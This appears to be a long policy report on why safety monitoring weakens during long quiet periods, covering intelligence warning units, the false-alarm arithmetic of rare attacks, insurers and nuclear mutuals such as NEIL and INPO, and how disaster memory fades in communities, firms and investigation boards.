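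People who report also need protection. Some FAA employees told investigators they feared retaliation for raising safety concerns, and one specialist refused to speak until her retirement was final. But protection may not be enough. Army pilots in the helicopter's unit said they felt free to raise concerns, yet they filed no near-miss reports about the airport. The NTSB points to research suggesting that pilots also stay silent because reporting takes effort and they doubt it will change anything. Telling people what happened can help. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its flights had set off collision warnings in airliners.

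Radar showed that about half of the helicopter flights on that part of Route 4 exceeded the altitude limit at some point, yet an agency that rewarded having few reports would have praised the Army for its zero. A regulator can catch such underreporting by comparing reports with data, such as radar tracks, that don't depend on anyone's willingness to report. Any reporting law, including the new ones for AI incidents, is weaker without this check.

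Asking for more reports brings back the problem of volume unless someone ranks them by danger. The NRC's method does this well, but it requires a detailed model of each plant and analysts with time to use it. Naval Reactors can rank reports with its simple pyramid of events because its engineers know the equipment well. An agency with neither models nor expert readers would probably do better to collect fewer reports and investigate each one properly.

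## Why have standing warning units been hard to keep in intelligence services?

A country planning a surprise attack tries to hide its preparations, so governments assign some intelligence officers to look for signs of one. This work, called strategic warning, aims to alert leaders to a major threat early enough for them to act. Tactical warning comes later, for example when a radar detects missiles in flight. The United States has set up several strategic warning units since 1950 and has closed or reorganized most of them.

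### What a warning analyst does differently

Most intelligence analysts try to work out what is most likely. They are also supposed to consider the worst case, but only warning analysts have that as their whole job. Euan Davis's *A Watchman for All Seasons* gives the example of an imaginary great power that threatens a small neighbour allied to the United States. A political analyst suspects that the power's leaders want to distract people at home, and an economic analyst calculates how long its supplies would take to arrive. A warning analyst asks whether the crisis might be cover for an attack on the United States itself, and checks where the power's submarines and bombers are and whether its museums are crating up their art.

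One alternative is to urge every analyst to keep the worst case in mind. Patton's *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, an insider's account of the early American system, compares this to a campaign against sin. Patton preferred a small group of specialists who would look at information only from the warning point of view and keep pestering everyone else about it, especially in calm periods.

### How an indicator list works

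Warning analysts write indicator lists in advance so that they know what to look for. Patton defined an indicator as a major step the Soviet Union would have to take before it was ready for war, and an indication as evidence that it was taking that step. For instance, moving bombers to forward bases would be an indicator, and a photograph of them there would be an indication.

Patton's colleagues sorted indicators into four successive stages: long-term efforts to build up particular forces, steps to ready the country for any eventuality, positioning of units for a specific attack, and actions just before it began. They also wrote lists of indicators for particular sources. American embassy staff in Moscow, for example, could watch for closed subway stations and fire engines missing from their usual places, which might mean the city was preparing to be bombed.

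Analysts look for patterns because a single indicator is weak evidence. Suppose each of three indicators has a 90% chance of appearing before an attack and a 20% chance of appearing in an ordinary month. If they are independent, seeing all three raises a 0.2% chance of attack to about 15%. But a big military exercise can produce all three at once, and then the second and third add almost no evidence of an attack.

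The method had some success in 1968. Several weeks before the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, the American warning staff reported that Soviet forces were ready to invade if the Kremlin chose to. The indicators couldn't show whether it would, and many analysts argued that fear of world opinion would hold it back.

Indicator lists have two weaknesses that matter in a long quiet period. First, as Weinbaum, Parachini and colleagues (2018) point out in *Perspectives and Opportunities in Intelligence for U.S. Leaders*, analysts can list the steps towards an event only if they have already imagined it. Second, the normal level of activity changes. Before 1967 the Soviet navy had no permanent squadron of surface ships in the Mediterranean, so a group of them appearing there would have looked alarming. A few years later a squadron was always present and slowly growing, and analysts' standards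 had drifted, much as the inspectors' did at Davis-Besse, until they treated it as normal.

### Twenty-eight false alarms for each true one

Suppose the chance of an attack in any month is 0.2%, or about one attack every 42 years. A warning unit raises the alarm before 90% of attacks, and in only 5% of months without one. That would be an excellent unit, yet most of its alarms would be false:

| | Chance in any month |
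|---|---|
| Attack, and the unit warns | 0.2% × 90% = 0.18% |
| No attack, but the unit warns | 99.8% × 5% = 4.99% |

Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 28 false alarms for every true one. An alarm is still useful because it raises the chance of attack from 0.2% to about 3.5%, but the leader who receives it will nearly always see no attack follow. The unit would raise an alarm about once every nineteen months, and there is a 90% chance that the first three would all be false. A leader who stopped listening after three alarms would usually do so within five years. An analyst who spent thirty years in the unit would raise about eighteen false alarms and have slightly less than a 50% chance of ever raising a true one.

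A warning unit can protect its reputation by issuing warnings less readily, but it will then miss more attacks. If a stricter standard cut the false-alarm rate to 1% and detection to 60%, there would be only about eight false alarms for each true one, but the unit would miss four attacks in ten instead of one. It could easily come to prefer the stricter standard, since false alarms embarrass it every few years and a missed attack may not happen in anyone's career. Long quiet periods may also make analysts less alert, as they do airport screeners who rarely see a weapon.

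A successful warning can look like a false alarm. An enemy that sees its target prepare may call off the attack, and the warning unit then gets blamed for the expense of preparing.

Euan Davis describes how warnings lost their effect before the Korean War. Analysts warned repeatedly about North Korea in the year before it invaded the South in June 1950, but its earlier troop movements had all turned out to be preparations for manoeuvres. In 1940 a well-placed German source gave the Dutch a series of invasion dates and then reported each postponement, which mostly irritated them. After the last warning, the deputy head of Dutch intelligence reportedly telephoned the German military attaché for reassurance, and the attaché's wife provided it a few hours before German troops crossed the border.

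A warning that implies a 3.5% chance of attack rarely justifies mobilizing an army, but it can justify a cheap precaution. If a precaution costs $10 million and would save $1 billion in an attack, its expected saving after such a warning is about $35 million. About nine hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began, Japanese bombers caught American planes parked wing tip to wing tip at Clark Field in the Philippines, although spreading them out would have taken little effort.

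### Sixty years of American reorganizations

| Body | Began | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Watch Committee, later with a National Indications Center | Around 1950; the centre in 1954 | Replaced in March 1975 |
| Strategic Warning Staff | March 1975 | Officials proposed abolishing it in January 1981 |
| National Intelligence Officer for Warning | October 1978 | Discontinued in 2011 |
| Defense Warning Network | 2012 | Its governing directive is still on the Pentagon's list |

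American agencies were still negotiating a charter for the Watch Committee, a group of senior officers from each agency, when North Korea invaded. CIA (1954) records the agencies' approval of the committee's permanent staff, the National Indications Center. According to Patton, the agencies sifted information over the weekend, the committee met on Wednesday, and a printed report went out on Friday. This weekly procedure was slow, but it gave the agencies practice at settling disagreements. In a crisis, the committee could send a conclusion to the White House within an hour.

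However, the centre depended on other agencies for its information. According to CIA's *The Watch Committee*, a memo that considered abolishing the centre, some information arrived late, unofficially or not at all. The need for agreement also produced bland reports. Critics disliked this "least common denominator approach", according to CIA's *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975).

The Strategic Warning Staff was meant to fix both problems. The agencies lent it ten analysts and were told to send it everything relevant. It could publish its own interpretation and note who disagreed. Critics had also wanted a narrower focus, so it concentrated on possible military action by the Soviet Union and its allies, by China, or by North Korea.

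Six years later that focus had become the main complaint. CIA's *Quo Vadis the Strategic Warning Staff* (1981) reports that 24 of the 31 alert memoranda issued since late 1978 had concerned countries outside the staff's usual work, such as Iran and Nicaragua. Some colleagues said the staff's analysts sat around waiting for World War III. The analysts worked at the Pentagon, while the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, who supervised them, worked at CIA headquarters in Langley with only two professional staff. In 1979 the head of the CIA had agreed to move three people from the Pentagon to help, but the transfer was never carried out. *Quo Vadis* proposed replacing the staff with six officers at headquarters covering the whole world.

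The post of officer for warning lasted until 2011, when the intelligence agencies made warning the job of every analyst. Strategic warning had already lost staff by then. Jack Davis (2003), a longtime CIA analyst, thought the cuts after the Cold War had reduced strategic warning much more than tactical warning. After the attacks of September 2001, leaders moved still more analysts from long-range warning to tactical work because they wanted to stop the next specific plot. This differs from the usual cycle of panic and neglect, in which a disaster brings new money.

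The military soon went in the other direction. In Pellerin's *DIA Five-Year Plan Updates Strategic Warning Mission* (2012), David Shedd, deputy director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, admitted that the agency had missed how close the Arab world was to revolt in late 2010. The agency planned to have military commands use a common set of indicators. The Department of Defense's *The Defense Warning Network* (2013) then set rules for linking warning staff across the armed forces, with a senior council and a small permanent staff. The directive is still listed in the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, though the listing doesn't show how well the network works.

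Civilian capacity has shrunk further. In August 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American agencies, announced that it would cut its staff by more than 40%. It also closed the group that wrote its long-range *Global Trends* reports. More firings began in June 2026 under an acting director, Bill Pulte, after President Trump had called for a "needed downsizing" (ABC7 San Francisco, *Trump's acting director of national intelligence begins firings at agency, sources say*, 2026). That month, DiMolfetta reported that officers on loan had apparently returned to their own agencies (*Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function*, 2026). In late July, Pulte announced a 30% staff reduction (DiMolfetta, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*, 2026).

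There was no longer a national warning officer to dismiss. But American warning staffs have usually relied on officers borrowed from other agencies, and an office that is sending those officers back would struggle to start a new warning staff.

### Israel's devil's advocate

Israel's experience shows that a warning unit can last for decades and still fail to change minds. In the spring of 1973, Israel's army feared an Egyptian attack and made expensive preparations, although military intelligence thought war unlikely. No war came, which gave military intelligence more authority when it made the same judgement that autumn. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

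After the war, military intelligence set up a small office to argue against the service's prevailing view. The office is known by the Aramaic phrase *ipcha mistabra*, roughly "the opposite is more likely". Its head can write directly to the chief of military intelligence and other senior decision makers.

Fifty years and a day after the 1973 attack, Hamas killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel. The Israeli press reported that the head of the office had warned more than once in the preceding weeks that Hamas might start a major confrontation. The New York Times reported that an analyst in a different unit had warned in July 2023 that a Hamas exercise matched a captured plan for a mass attack. A colonel dismissed the idea as imaginary. The army's inquiry, summarized in February 2025, found that intelligence officers had long believed Hamas was deterred and didn't want a full-scale war.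 They had known of the plan but thought Hamas couldn't carry it out.

These warnings may look better in hindsight than they did at the time, because nobody has published a list of the office's warnings that came to nothing. A professional dissenter is also easy to ignore. If the office would have objected whatever the evidence, a busy general learns nothing about the danger from the fact that it objected. The office can then persuade only through the quality of its argument, and only if the general reads it closely.

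### Should every analyst be a warning analyst?

The CIA's doctrine has long been that every analyst is a warning analyst. The usual case for this, as Weinbaum and colleagues describe it, is that a separate unit can depend too much on the personality of its head, and that other analysts may leave warning to it. But if everyone is responsible for warning, nobody in particular is to blame when it fails.

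Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, drew on the literature and discussions with practitioners to examine the dispute over dedicated warning staff. Supporters often say that good warning analysts have a rare temperament. Proctor found that nobody had shown how the qualities supporters list, such as initiative and a willingness to be wrong, differ from those of any good analyst. Training might also help ordinary analysts think about unlikely possibilities.

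But Proctor doubted that whole offices could do this. Their customers mostly want current news, and promotion often depends on how much an analyst publishes. Once an office has settled on an interpretation, the analysts who developed it find it hard to challenge. Proctor therefore concluded that every analyst shares responsibility for warning, but somebody has to specialize in it. This could mean a dedicated office, a mixed arrangement or an official in each agency who promotes the work.

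The record of surprises doesn't show whether having a national warning officer makes them less likely. The United States still had one when the Arab revolts began in December 2010 but had none when Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Intelligence officials insisted that they had warned about Crimea, while some policymakers replied that the warning came too late or that nothing useful could have been done. Nobody has compared results with and without such an officer over enough cases to separate the officer's effect from luck.

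Proctor's argument about incentives still seems persuasive because it doesn't depend on finding unusual people. An analyst who has to brief a general every morning will spend little time on an attack that probably won't come this year. An analyst without that duty can spend more time on it but will look idle for years, so a dedicated unit needs protection from efficiency reviews.

### Getting a warning answered

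Access to decision makers helps a warning unit stay useful, and the Strategic Warning Staff was criticized for being too far from them. It could send urgent notices straight to the president, but its daily business depended on telephone calls and a shuttle bus to CIA headquarters. Proctor suggests that leaders may listen more readily to their regular briefer or a trusted adviser than to a warning officer.

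A warning unit also needs some control over what the agencies collect. When one indicator appears, its analysts have to find out quickly whether the others are present. They may also need different sources. The Defense Intelligence Agency missed the Arab revolts partly because its contacts were mostly people in power. The 2013 directive requires that agency to respond when the warning network asks it to change what it collects, but it can refuse.

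Third, leaders had no duty to answer the American units' warnings. In Jack Davis's account of September 2001, intelligence agencies had warned that a major terrorist attack inside the United States was increasingly likely, and officials believed them. The officials still didn't take measures in proportion to the danger, partly because these would have been expensive and unpopular. A rule like the 90-day deadline for answering American crash investigators could require a named official to state in writing what the government will do about a warning.

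Such a duty would probably also make warning units easier to keep. The Defense Warning Network's handbook has a numbered scale that runs up to an imminent crisis. If leaders agreed in advance which precautions to take at each level, they would respond modestly to a warning that raised the chance of attack to 3.5%, and they would not count a month without an attack as the unit's mistake. They could then judge the unit over many years by whether attacks followed about 3.5% of such warnings.

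## Do insurers and mutuals keep monitoring when governments lose interest?

A government can close a warning unit in a quiet year without losing money, but an insurer has promised to pay for the next accident, however long ago the last one happened. Insurers have inspected boilers and factories for this reason since the nineteenth century, and some legal scholars think they could take over part of a regulator's job.

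### Why an insurer might stay alert

An insurer sees many more accidents than any one of its customers does. If a steam boiler has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding each year, a factory owner with one boiler will probably never see an explosion. A company that insures 10,000 of them pays for about ten explosions a year, so it never goes long without a reminder of why inspection matters.

Insurers can also act on a danger as part of their ordinary business, because they set a new price every year and can charge careless customers more or refuse to cover the worst of them.

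Monitoring by insurers works only if losses are large enough to hurt the insurer but small enough for it to pay. The law also has to make firms pay for the harm they cause, because a firm that can go bankrupt and leave its victims uncompensated has little reason to buy much cover. Finally, inspections have to reveal faults that predict losses, or the insurer has to guess what premium to charge.

### Boilers and cotton mills

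Boilers met these conditions well. Explosions were common in nineteenth-century America, and one on the steamboat Sultana in 1865 killed more than 1,100 people. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded the next year, sold inspection and insurance together. Its inspectors examined each boiler before the company insured it and regularly afterwards. Boiler insurers have typically spent more on inspections than on claims, so their customers are paying mainly for inspection, backed by insurance.

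Hartford's engineers also wrote standards for building boilers, long before most states had any. Many states now accept an insurer's inspection in place of a government one. Explosions became much rarer, but steel improved and states passed boiler laws over the same period, so the decline wasn't due to insurers alone.

Factory owners went further and insured each other. In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, asked for a lower premium after paying for better fire protection. The insurer refused, so Allen helped set up a mutual, an insurer owned by the firms it insures, so that members pay for one another's losses. It accepted only well-protected factories, inspected them, and returned unspent premiums to the members. Other mill owners copied the idea, and several of these mutuals eventually merged into the company now called FM. It still sends engineers to its members' sites and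 runs large fire tests at a research centre in Rhode Island.

### One accident, 95 bills

The United States has applied both ideas to nuclear power. In the 1950s utilities were reluctant to build reactors, because damages from one bad accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited their liability to $560 million for one accident. Owners had to buy the private insurance then available, about $60 million, and the government promised to cover the other $500 million. For large reactors, the industry has since taken over the government's share. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current layers, which pay for harm to the public:

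| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| First | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of 95 reactors, after the accident | About $158 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion in all |
| Surcharge | The same owners | 5% more, or about $0.75 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

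Owners pay for the first layer with an ordinary premium that averages about $1.5 million a year per site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They pay into the second layer only if an accident uses up the first. The federal regulation (eCFR) limits this retrospective charge to about $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting all of it would take about seven years. No accident has triggered the charge. The most expensive so far, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, cost the insurance pools about $71 million.

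A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.66 billion for an accident at another company's plant, so it has good reason to watch how other companies run theirs. But the charge gives owners very little extra reason to be careful at their own plants, because it is the same for every reactor, however safe, and the owner of the damaged plant pays no more per reactor than anyone else. A company with one reactor would therefore pay only about 1% of the second layer after its own accident.

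Critics also call the liability limit a subsidy. Owners aren't liable for damage above the limit, so they save nothing by preventing it. The Congressional Research Service calculates that damages from the Fukushima accident have passed $90 billion, whereas the limit for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion.

Owners have more to lose on their own sites. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, but its owner had only $300 million of property insurance. The NRC now requires at least $1.06 billion of cover at each site for stabilizing and decontaminating a damaged plant. Only one insurer offers it: Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the utilities.

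NEIL aims to hold enough money for two losses at the policy limit. If that runs out, it can bill its members for up to ten times a base amount, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiaries*. It also employs nuclear engineers to help members prevent losses.

But NEIL sees too few serious accidents to learn from them the way a boiler insurer can. If each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, a group of 95 would have one about every 105 years. So NEIL needs another way to tell good plants from bad ones, and it gets much of its information from an organization the industry created after Three Mile Island.

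### How Three Mile Island led to INPO

On 28 March 1979 a valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant that later had the corroded reactor lid. Operators there also cut back the emergency water, but the reactor was at low power and they recognized the problem in time. The same company had designed both reactors, and one of its engineers urged the company to warn its other customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island.

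Later that year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share lessons like this one and to hold plants to standards above the legal minimum. The retrospective charge was then only $5 million per reactor, so avoiding it probably wasn't their main motive. They had more reason to fear that another accident anywhere would turn the public and the government against every plant. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main scholarly account of INPO, takes its title from this shared fate and judges the industry's self-regulation a surprising success.

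Every American company that operates a nuclear power plant belongs to INPO. It has about 375 staff, some on loan from the utilities, and borrows about 650 more people a year for short visits. Its teams examine each plant roughly every two years, watch crews handle simulated emergencies, and score the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (margin of safety substantially reduced).

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) tells the company's chief executive the score privately. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) traces this practice to a 1983 workshop for chief executives. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session each year where the executives see the plants ranked from best to worst. An executive whose plant ranks near the bottom has to face colleagues who would help pay for an accident there.

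If a company still doesn't improve, INPO can go to its board of directors and, as a last resort, suspend its membership. INPO had never suspended a member by 2007, but it noted that suspension would make it harder for a company to get the insurance the law requires. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* says that INPO also shares its evaluation reports with NEIL, and that the results affect what members pay for insurance. The ratings therefore give NEIL information it couldn't get from accidents. Embarrassment in front of other executives adds pressure that doesn't depend on insurance.

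Even so, INPO may need a strong regulator behind it. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant for years with little effect before the NRC found operators asleep on duty and shut the plant down in 1987. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives soon left. Trout (2025) argues more generally in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that a constant threat of government intervention can make private regulation more effective. If so, private monitoring may weaken when the government loses interest.

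INPO says that plant staff speak frankly because its reports stay private, but this confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking whether low ratings predict trouble. Trout reports that the liability insurers' inspection ratings correlate with NRC reports and with an INPO safety index. This correlation suggests that all three measure something real, although they could share blind spots. Neither INPO's regular evaluations nor the NRC's inspections prevented the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

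### INPO relaxed too

American nuclear plants have become much more reliable since INPO began. In the early 1980s a typical plant had six automatic shutdowns a year and produced about 63% of the electricity it could have. By 2007 most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a typical year, and the median plant produced more than 91% of the electricity it could have.

INPO responded to the good record by easing its monitoring. In 2021 it introduced a lighter visit midway between full reviews, partly to reduce the burden on the best plants. The basic team is four people, compared with 18 to 25 for a full review, though INPO sends more people to plants it is worried about. The NRC cut its own inspections for a similar reason about five years later.

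INPO's staff still analyse data from every plant continuously, however, and send each one a summary twice a quarter. When sudden shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, INPO noticed and worked with the industry on corrective measures. Analysing data costs much less than visiting plants, so it may be easier to sustain through a quiet period. But the data may not show what a visitor would see, such as a crew that has stopped taking alarms seriously.

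### Shipping clubs

Shipowners have a similar arrangement across national borders. Twelve mutuals, known as protection and indemnity clubs, insure about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage against claims for oil spills, injured crew and wrecks. Each club pays roughly the first $10 million of a claim, and the clubs share any cost above that. A club can send a surveyor to inspect a ship, require repairs or refuse cover.

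An owner can escape this scrutiny by finding a less demanding insurer. Since 2022, hundreds of old tankers have carried Russian oil without cover from these clubs. A club's refusal to insure a ship improves safety only if ports and governments also turn away ships that lack proper cover.

### When competition makes insurers careless

Unlike NEIL, most insurers have competitors. After several years with few claims, they tend to cut prices and ask fewer questions to win customers, which the industry calls a soft market. It usually ends when a large loss drives some insurers out and the rest raise their prices, so private insurance has its own cycle of panic and neglect.

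Suppose a plant has a 2% chance each year of a $100 million loss. A fair premium would be at least $2 million. A rival that charges $1 million has about a 90% chance of going five years without a claim from that plant, and until a claim comes it looks like the better business. The careful insurer loses the customer and any influence over how the plant operates. A large insurer that undercharges will discover its mistake sooner because it covers many plants, unless one rare event would hit most of them at once.

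A mutual has less reason to undercut anyone, since its customers are also its owners and would have to cover the shortfall. The shipping clubs also have an agreement that limits how far one club can undercut another to attract its members. Trout likewise argues that a specialized mutual with no competitors would do most to prevent catastrophic losses. (Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, so has a commercial interest in the subject.)

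### The cover that disappeared

Terrorism insurance shows how badly ordinary insurers can misjudge a rare disaster. Before September 2001, American commercial policies typically included terrorism at no extra charge, although earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion. Chicago's O'Hare Airport had been paying $125,000 a year for $750 million of cover. Afterwards it paid $6.9 million for $150 million of cover, about 275 times as much per dollar insured.

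Many insurers stopped covering terrorism. In 2002 Congress required them to offer the coverage again and agreed to pay much of the cost of the largest attacks. Britain had set up a state-backed scheme in 1993, when insurers withdrew from the market after IRA bombings in London.

Trout found that life insurers include pandemics in their models and coped fairly well with Covid-19. But insurers that sold business interruption cover had not expected long lockdowns, and some who thought their policies excluded pandemics lost in court. Insurers then wrote clearer exclusions. Governments had already paid for much of the damage through emergency support for businesses.

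Cyber insurers have done better at setting prices overall. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year. When claims jumped in 2020 and 2021, they raised prices, and many began to require customers to use multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code sent to a phone. They have protected themselves from the worst attacks mainly by limiting what they cover. In 2023 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, began requiring its insurers to exclude catastrophic state-backed attacks.

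Trout concludes that insurers price recognized dangers fairly well but fail badly with those they haven't thought of. But recognizing a danger can lead an insurer to exclude it from coverage, and an insurer that won't pay for a disaster has no financial reason to help prevent it.

### Did insurers make anyone safer?

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz think enthusiasts for regulation by insurance exaggerate what insurers achieve. Insurance can make people less careful because somebody else will pay for the loss, a problem known as moral hazard. Most of what insurers do to reduce losses, such as making customers pay part of each claim, only counteracts this effect. Suppose an uninsured factory has a 2% chance of a fire each year. If insurance makes the owner careless, the chance might rise to 3%. The insurer's inspections might then lower it to 2.2%, which is still higher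 than it was without insurance.

Their main opponents are Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, whose *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) argues that insurers are sometimes better than governments at collecting and using the information needed to regulate safety. A shorter version from the Cato Institute adds that regulators, unlike insurers, are not paid for performance. This is a good argument about insurers' motives, but it doesn't show how often insurers act on them.

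Comparing insured firms with others doesn't settle the dispute either. Allen's mutual accepted only well-protected mills, so its members would have had fewer fires than other mills even if its inspectors had never visited again. American reactors have improved since 1979, but it's hard to credit NEIL or INPO alone, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

There is some evidence that insurers judged nuclear risk better than the government did. Trout describes a 1981 study that inferred from insurance premiums a rate of about one serious accident every 400 reactor-years. The government's best-known estimate was one every 20,000 reactor-years. An analysis published by the NRC in 1992 found that accidents up to then fitted the insurers' figure better. But premiums also include profit and a margin for uncertainty, so they are only a rough guide to what insurers expect.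 Today's average premium would cover a full $500 million payout at each site once every 333 years, yet American sites have together run for well over 2,000 years without such a loss.

Better evidence that insurers can change behaviour comes from underground fuel tanks, which can pollute drinking water when they leak. Michigan used to pay for cleanups from a state fund that didn't charge owners of risky tanks more. It then closed the fund to new leaks, and owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for old or badly built tanks. The economists Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White estimated in 2011 that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%, largely because owners closed or replaced tanks that were likely to leak. The study compares private insurance with a state fund, so it can't show whether tanks were safer than they would have been without insurance. Leaks are also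 common enough for insurers to learn which tanks are dangerous, whereas a nuclear insurer may wait a century for its next serious accident.

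## How are past disasters kept in memory?

By the time a nuclear insurer faces its next serious accident, everyone who dealt with the last one may have left. Governments and communities have tried to preserve the memory of disasters after the people who experienced them are gone, using investigation boards, carved stones, annual drills and archives. These methods must counter a strong tendency to forget, which researchers have measured in both villages and companies.

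### Twenty-five years of building uphill

Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, used where people chose to build as evidence of whether they remembered past floods. They selected seven extreme floods between 1118 and 1845 on the Vltava, the river that runs through Prague. They collected the founding dates of 1,293 towns and villages across what is now the Czech Republic and measured how high each stood above the nearest watercourse. They then compared settlements founded in the 50 years after each flood with those founded in the 25 years before it.

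For 25 years after a flood, people founded new settlements on higher ground, but in the next 25 years they returned to building at about the old height. Fanta and colleagues conclude that the memory of a flood depends on living witnesses, and that chronicles had little effect on where ordinary people built. If a flood of this size has a 1% chance of happening in any year, there is about a 78% chance that the next one will come more than 25 years after the last, when people are no longer choosing higher ground.

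The evidence is less clear than the conclusion suggests. Settlements outside the Vltava basin, the intended control group, showed the same rise and fall, and the rise was larger. The researchers think this is because many of the floods struck much of Central Europe, which is plausible but leaves the study without a real comparison. The share of new settlements inside the area that a 100-year flood would cover also did not differ significantly between the periods before and after a flood. Founders who remembered past floods perfectly might still have chosen the riverbank, since they needed water every day and a great flood came only once in several generations.

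Other researchers put the limit of living memory at about three generations. A Strasbourg chronicler wrote that nobody alive in 1343 had seen or heard of such a large flood on the Rhine. *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343* infers from this remark that floods of that size happened at most about once a century.

### Companies forget too

Companies forget past disasters even though they have files and training departments. Madsen and Desai (2010) found that organizations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failures than from successes, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly.

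NASA counted near misses as successes before the Challenger accident, and did so again before the loss of Columbia. In October 2002, a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Atlantis and dented part of a booster. The mission succeeded and NASA kept flying. Three months later, foam from the same part of Columbia's tank fatally damaged that shuttle. An organization that has gone a long time without an accident has only its own successes to learn from, so it has good reason to study other organizations' failures, as Naval Reactors does in its Challenger seminar.

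Organizations gradually forget what they learn from failure. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) examined why firms alternate between learning and forgetting. It covered 146 pharmaceutical firms between 1997 and 2004, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?* After a serious drug error, firms ran more extensive clinical trials and published more about the results. Then the press lost interest, managers felt safe because no other error had occurred, and developing new products or cutting costs seemed more urgent.

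The study also found that a serious error leads a firm to focus more on safety and less on efficiency and innovation. This suggests that forgetting is partly a reaction to the safety measures themselves. A firm that responds to a disaster by restricting everything neglects its other goals, and each of them later becomes an argument for relaxing the restrictions. A smaller change that staff can tolerate may last longer.

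### Keeping old accidents open

The US National Transportation Safety Board employs people to keep past accidents from being forgotten. Congress created the board in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation. A 1974 law made it fully independent because its investigators may find that the department's own regulators were partly to blame for an accident, as they did after the 2025 collision in Washington.

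The board investigates accidents, votes on the probable cause, publishes the evidence and makes recommendations, but it can't write rules or fine anyone. Lawyers can't use its conclusions as evidence in suits for damages, so companies have less reason to dispute the wording. Each recommendation stays open until the board decides to close it. If the recipient's reply is inadequate, the recommendation can stay open for decades, long after its author has retired.

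Safety recommendations can take decades to be carried out, as happened with automatic train control in the United States. In 1969 two trains collided head-on at Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The National Transportation Safety Board soon began calling for automatic systems that stop a train when its crew misses a signal, and repeated the call after later crashes while railroads objected to the cost. In September 2008 a commuter train ran through a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress required the systems on many main lines the following month, and railroads finished installing them at the end of 2020.

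The recommendation probably outlasted nearly everyone who had worked on it, though Congress acted only after another disaster. Persisting with a recommendation doesn't cure panic and neglect, but it means a worked-out remedy is ready during the short period when politicians are paying attention.

The board reports that recipients have acted on more than 80% of its recommendations, which is impressive for a body that cannot compel anyone. But the board itself judges which responses are acceptable, and it could raise the figure by asking for less. The recommendations not acted on may also include some of the most important changes, since companies and regulators have the most reason to resist expensive ones.

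### A board that Congress keeps having to rescue

Congress modeled the Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the Deepwater Horizon blowout, on the National Transportation Safety Board. The Chemical Safety Board began work in 1998 and has fewer than 50 staff. The White House wants to close it, arguing that it duplicates the work of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, disagrees in Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*. He says those agencies mainly check whether a company broke existing rules, whereas the board can look for causes that no rule covers, such as tired workers or a change of management.

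By January 2026, President Trump's administrations had asked Congress to abolish the Chemical Safety Board in five budget requests, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. The board had to publish a sixth request itself, its *Budget Request FY 2027*, which proposes $0 in funding. Congress has refused so far and provided $14 million for 2026. A House bill would cut this to $8 million for 2027, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Interior Environment and Related Agencies Summary*. The House sought a similar cut for 2026 before agreeing to $14 million. In early December 2026, Congress had not settled the board's 2027 funding. A stopgap law was keeping federal spending generally at current levels until 11 December, according to OPB's *Congress averts a government shutdown ahead of the midterms* (2026).

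The board may lose its last members before its money runs out. It should have five members, but in January 2026 it had two, too few for a quorum, and both of their terms end in February 2027. Without new appointments, nobody would then be able to approve its investigators' reports.

Interrupting investigations also does damage. When the government shut down in October 2025, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) planned to send home 40 of its 44 staff, according to its *CSB Lapse Plan Summary* (2025). The board will never investigate a fire that month at a Chevron refinery in California, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Refinery fires, other chemical disasters may no longer get safety investigations*. Other refineries will have less to learn from that fire.

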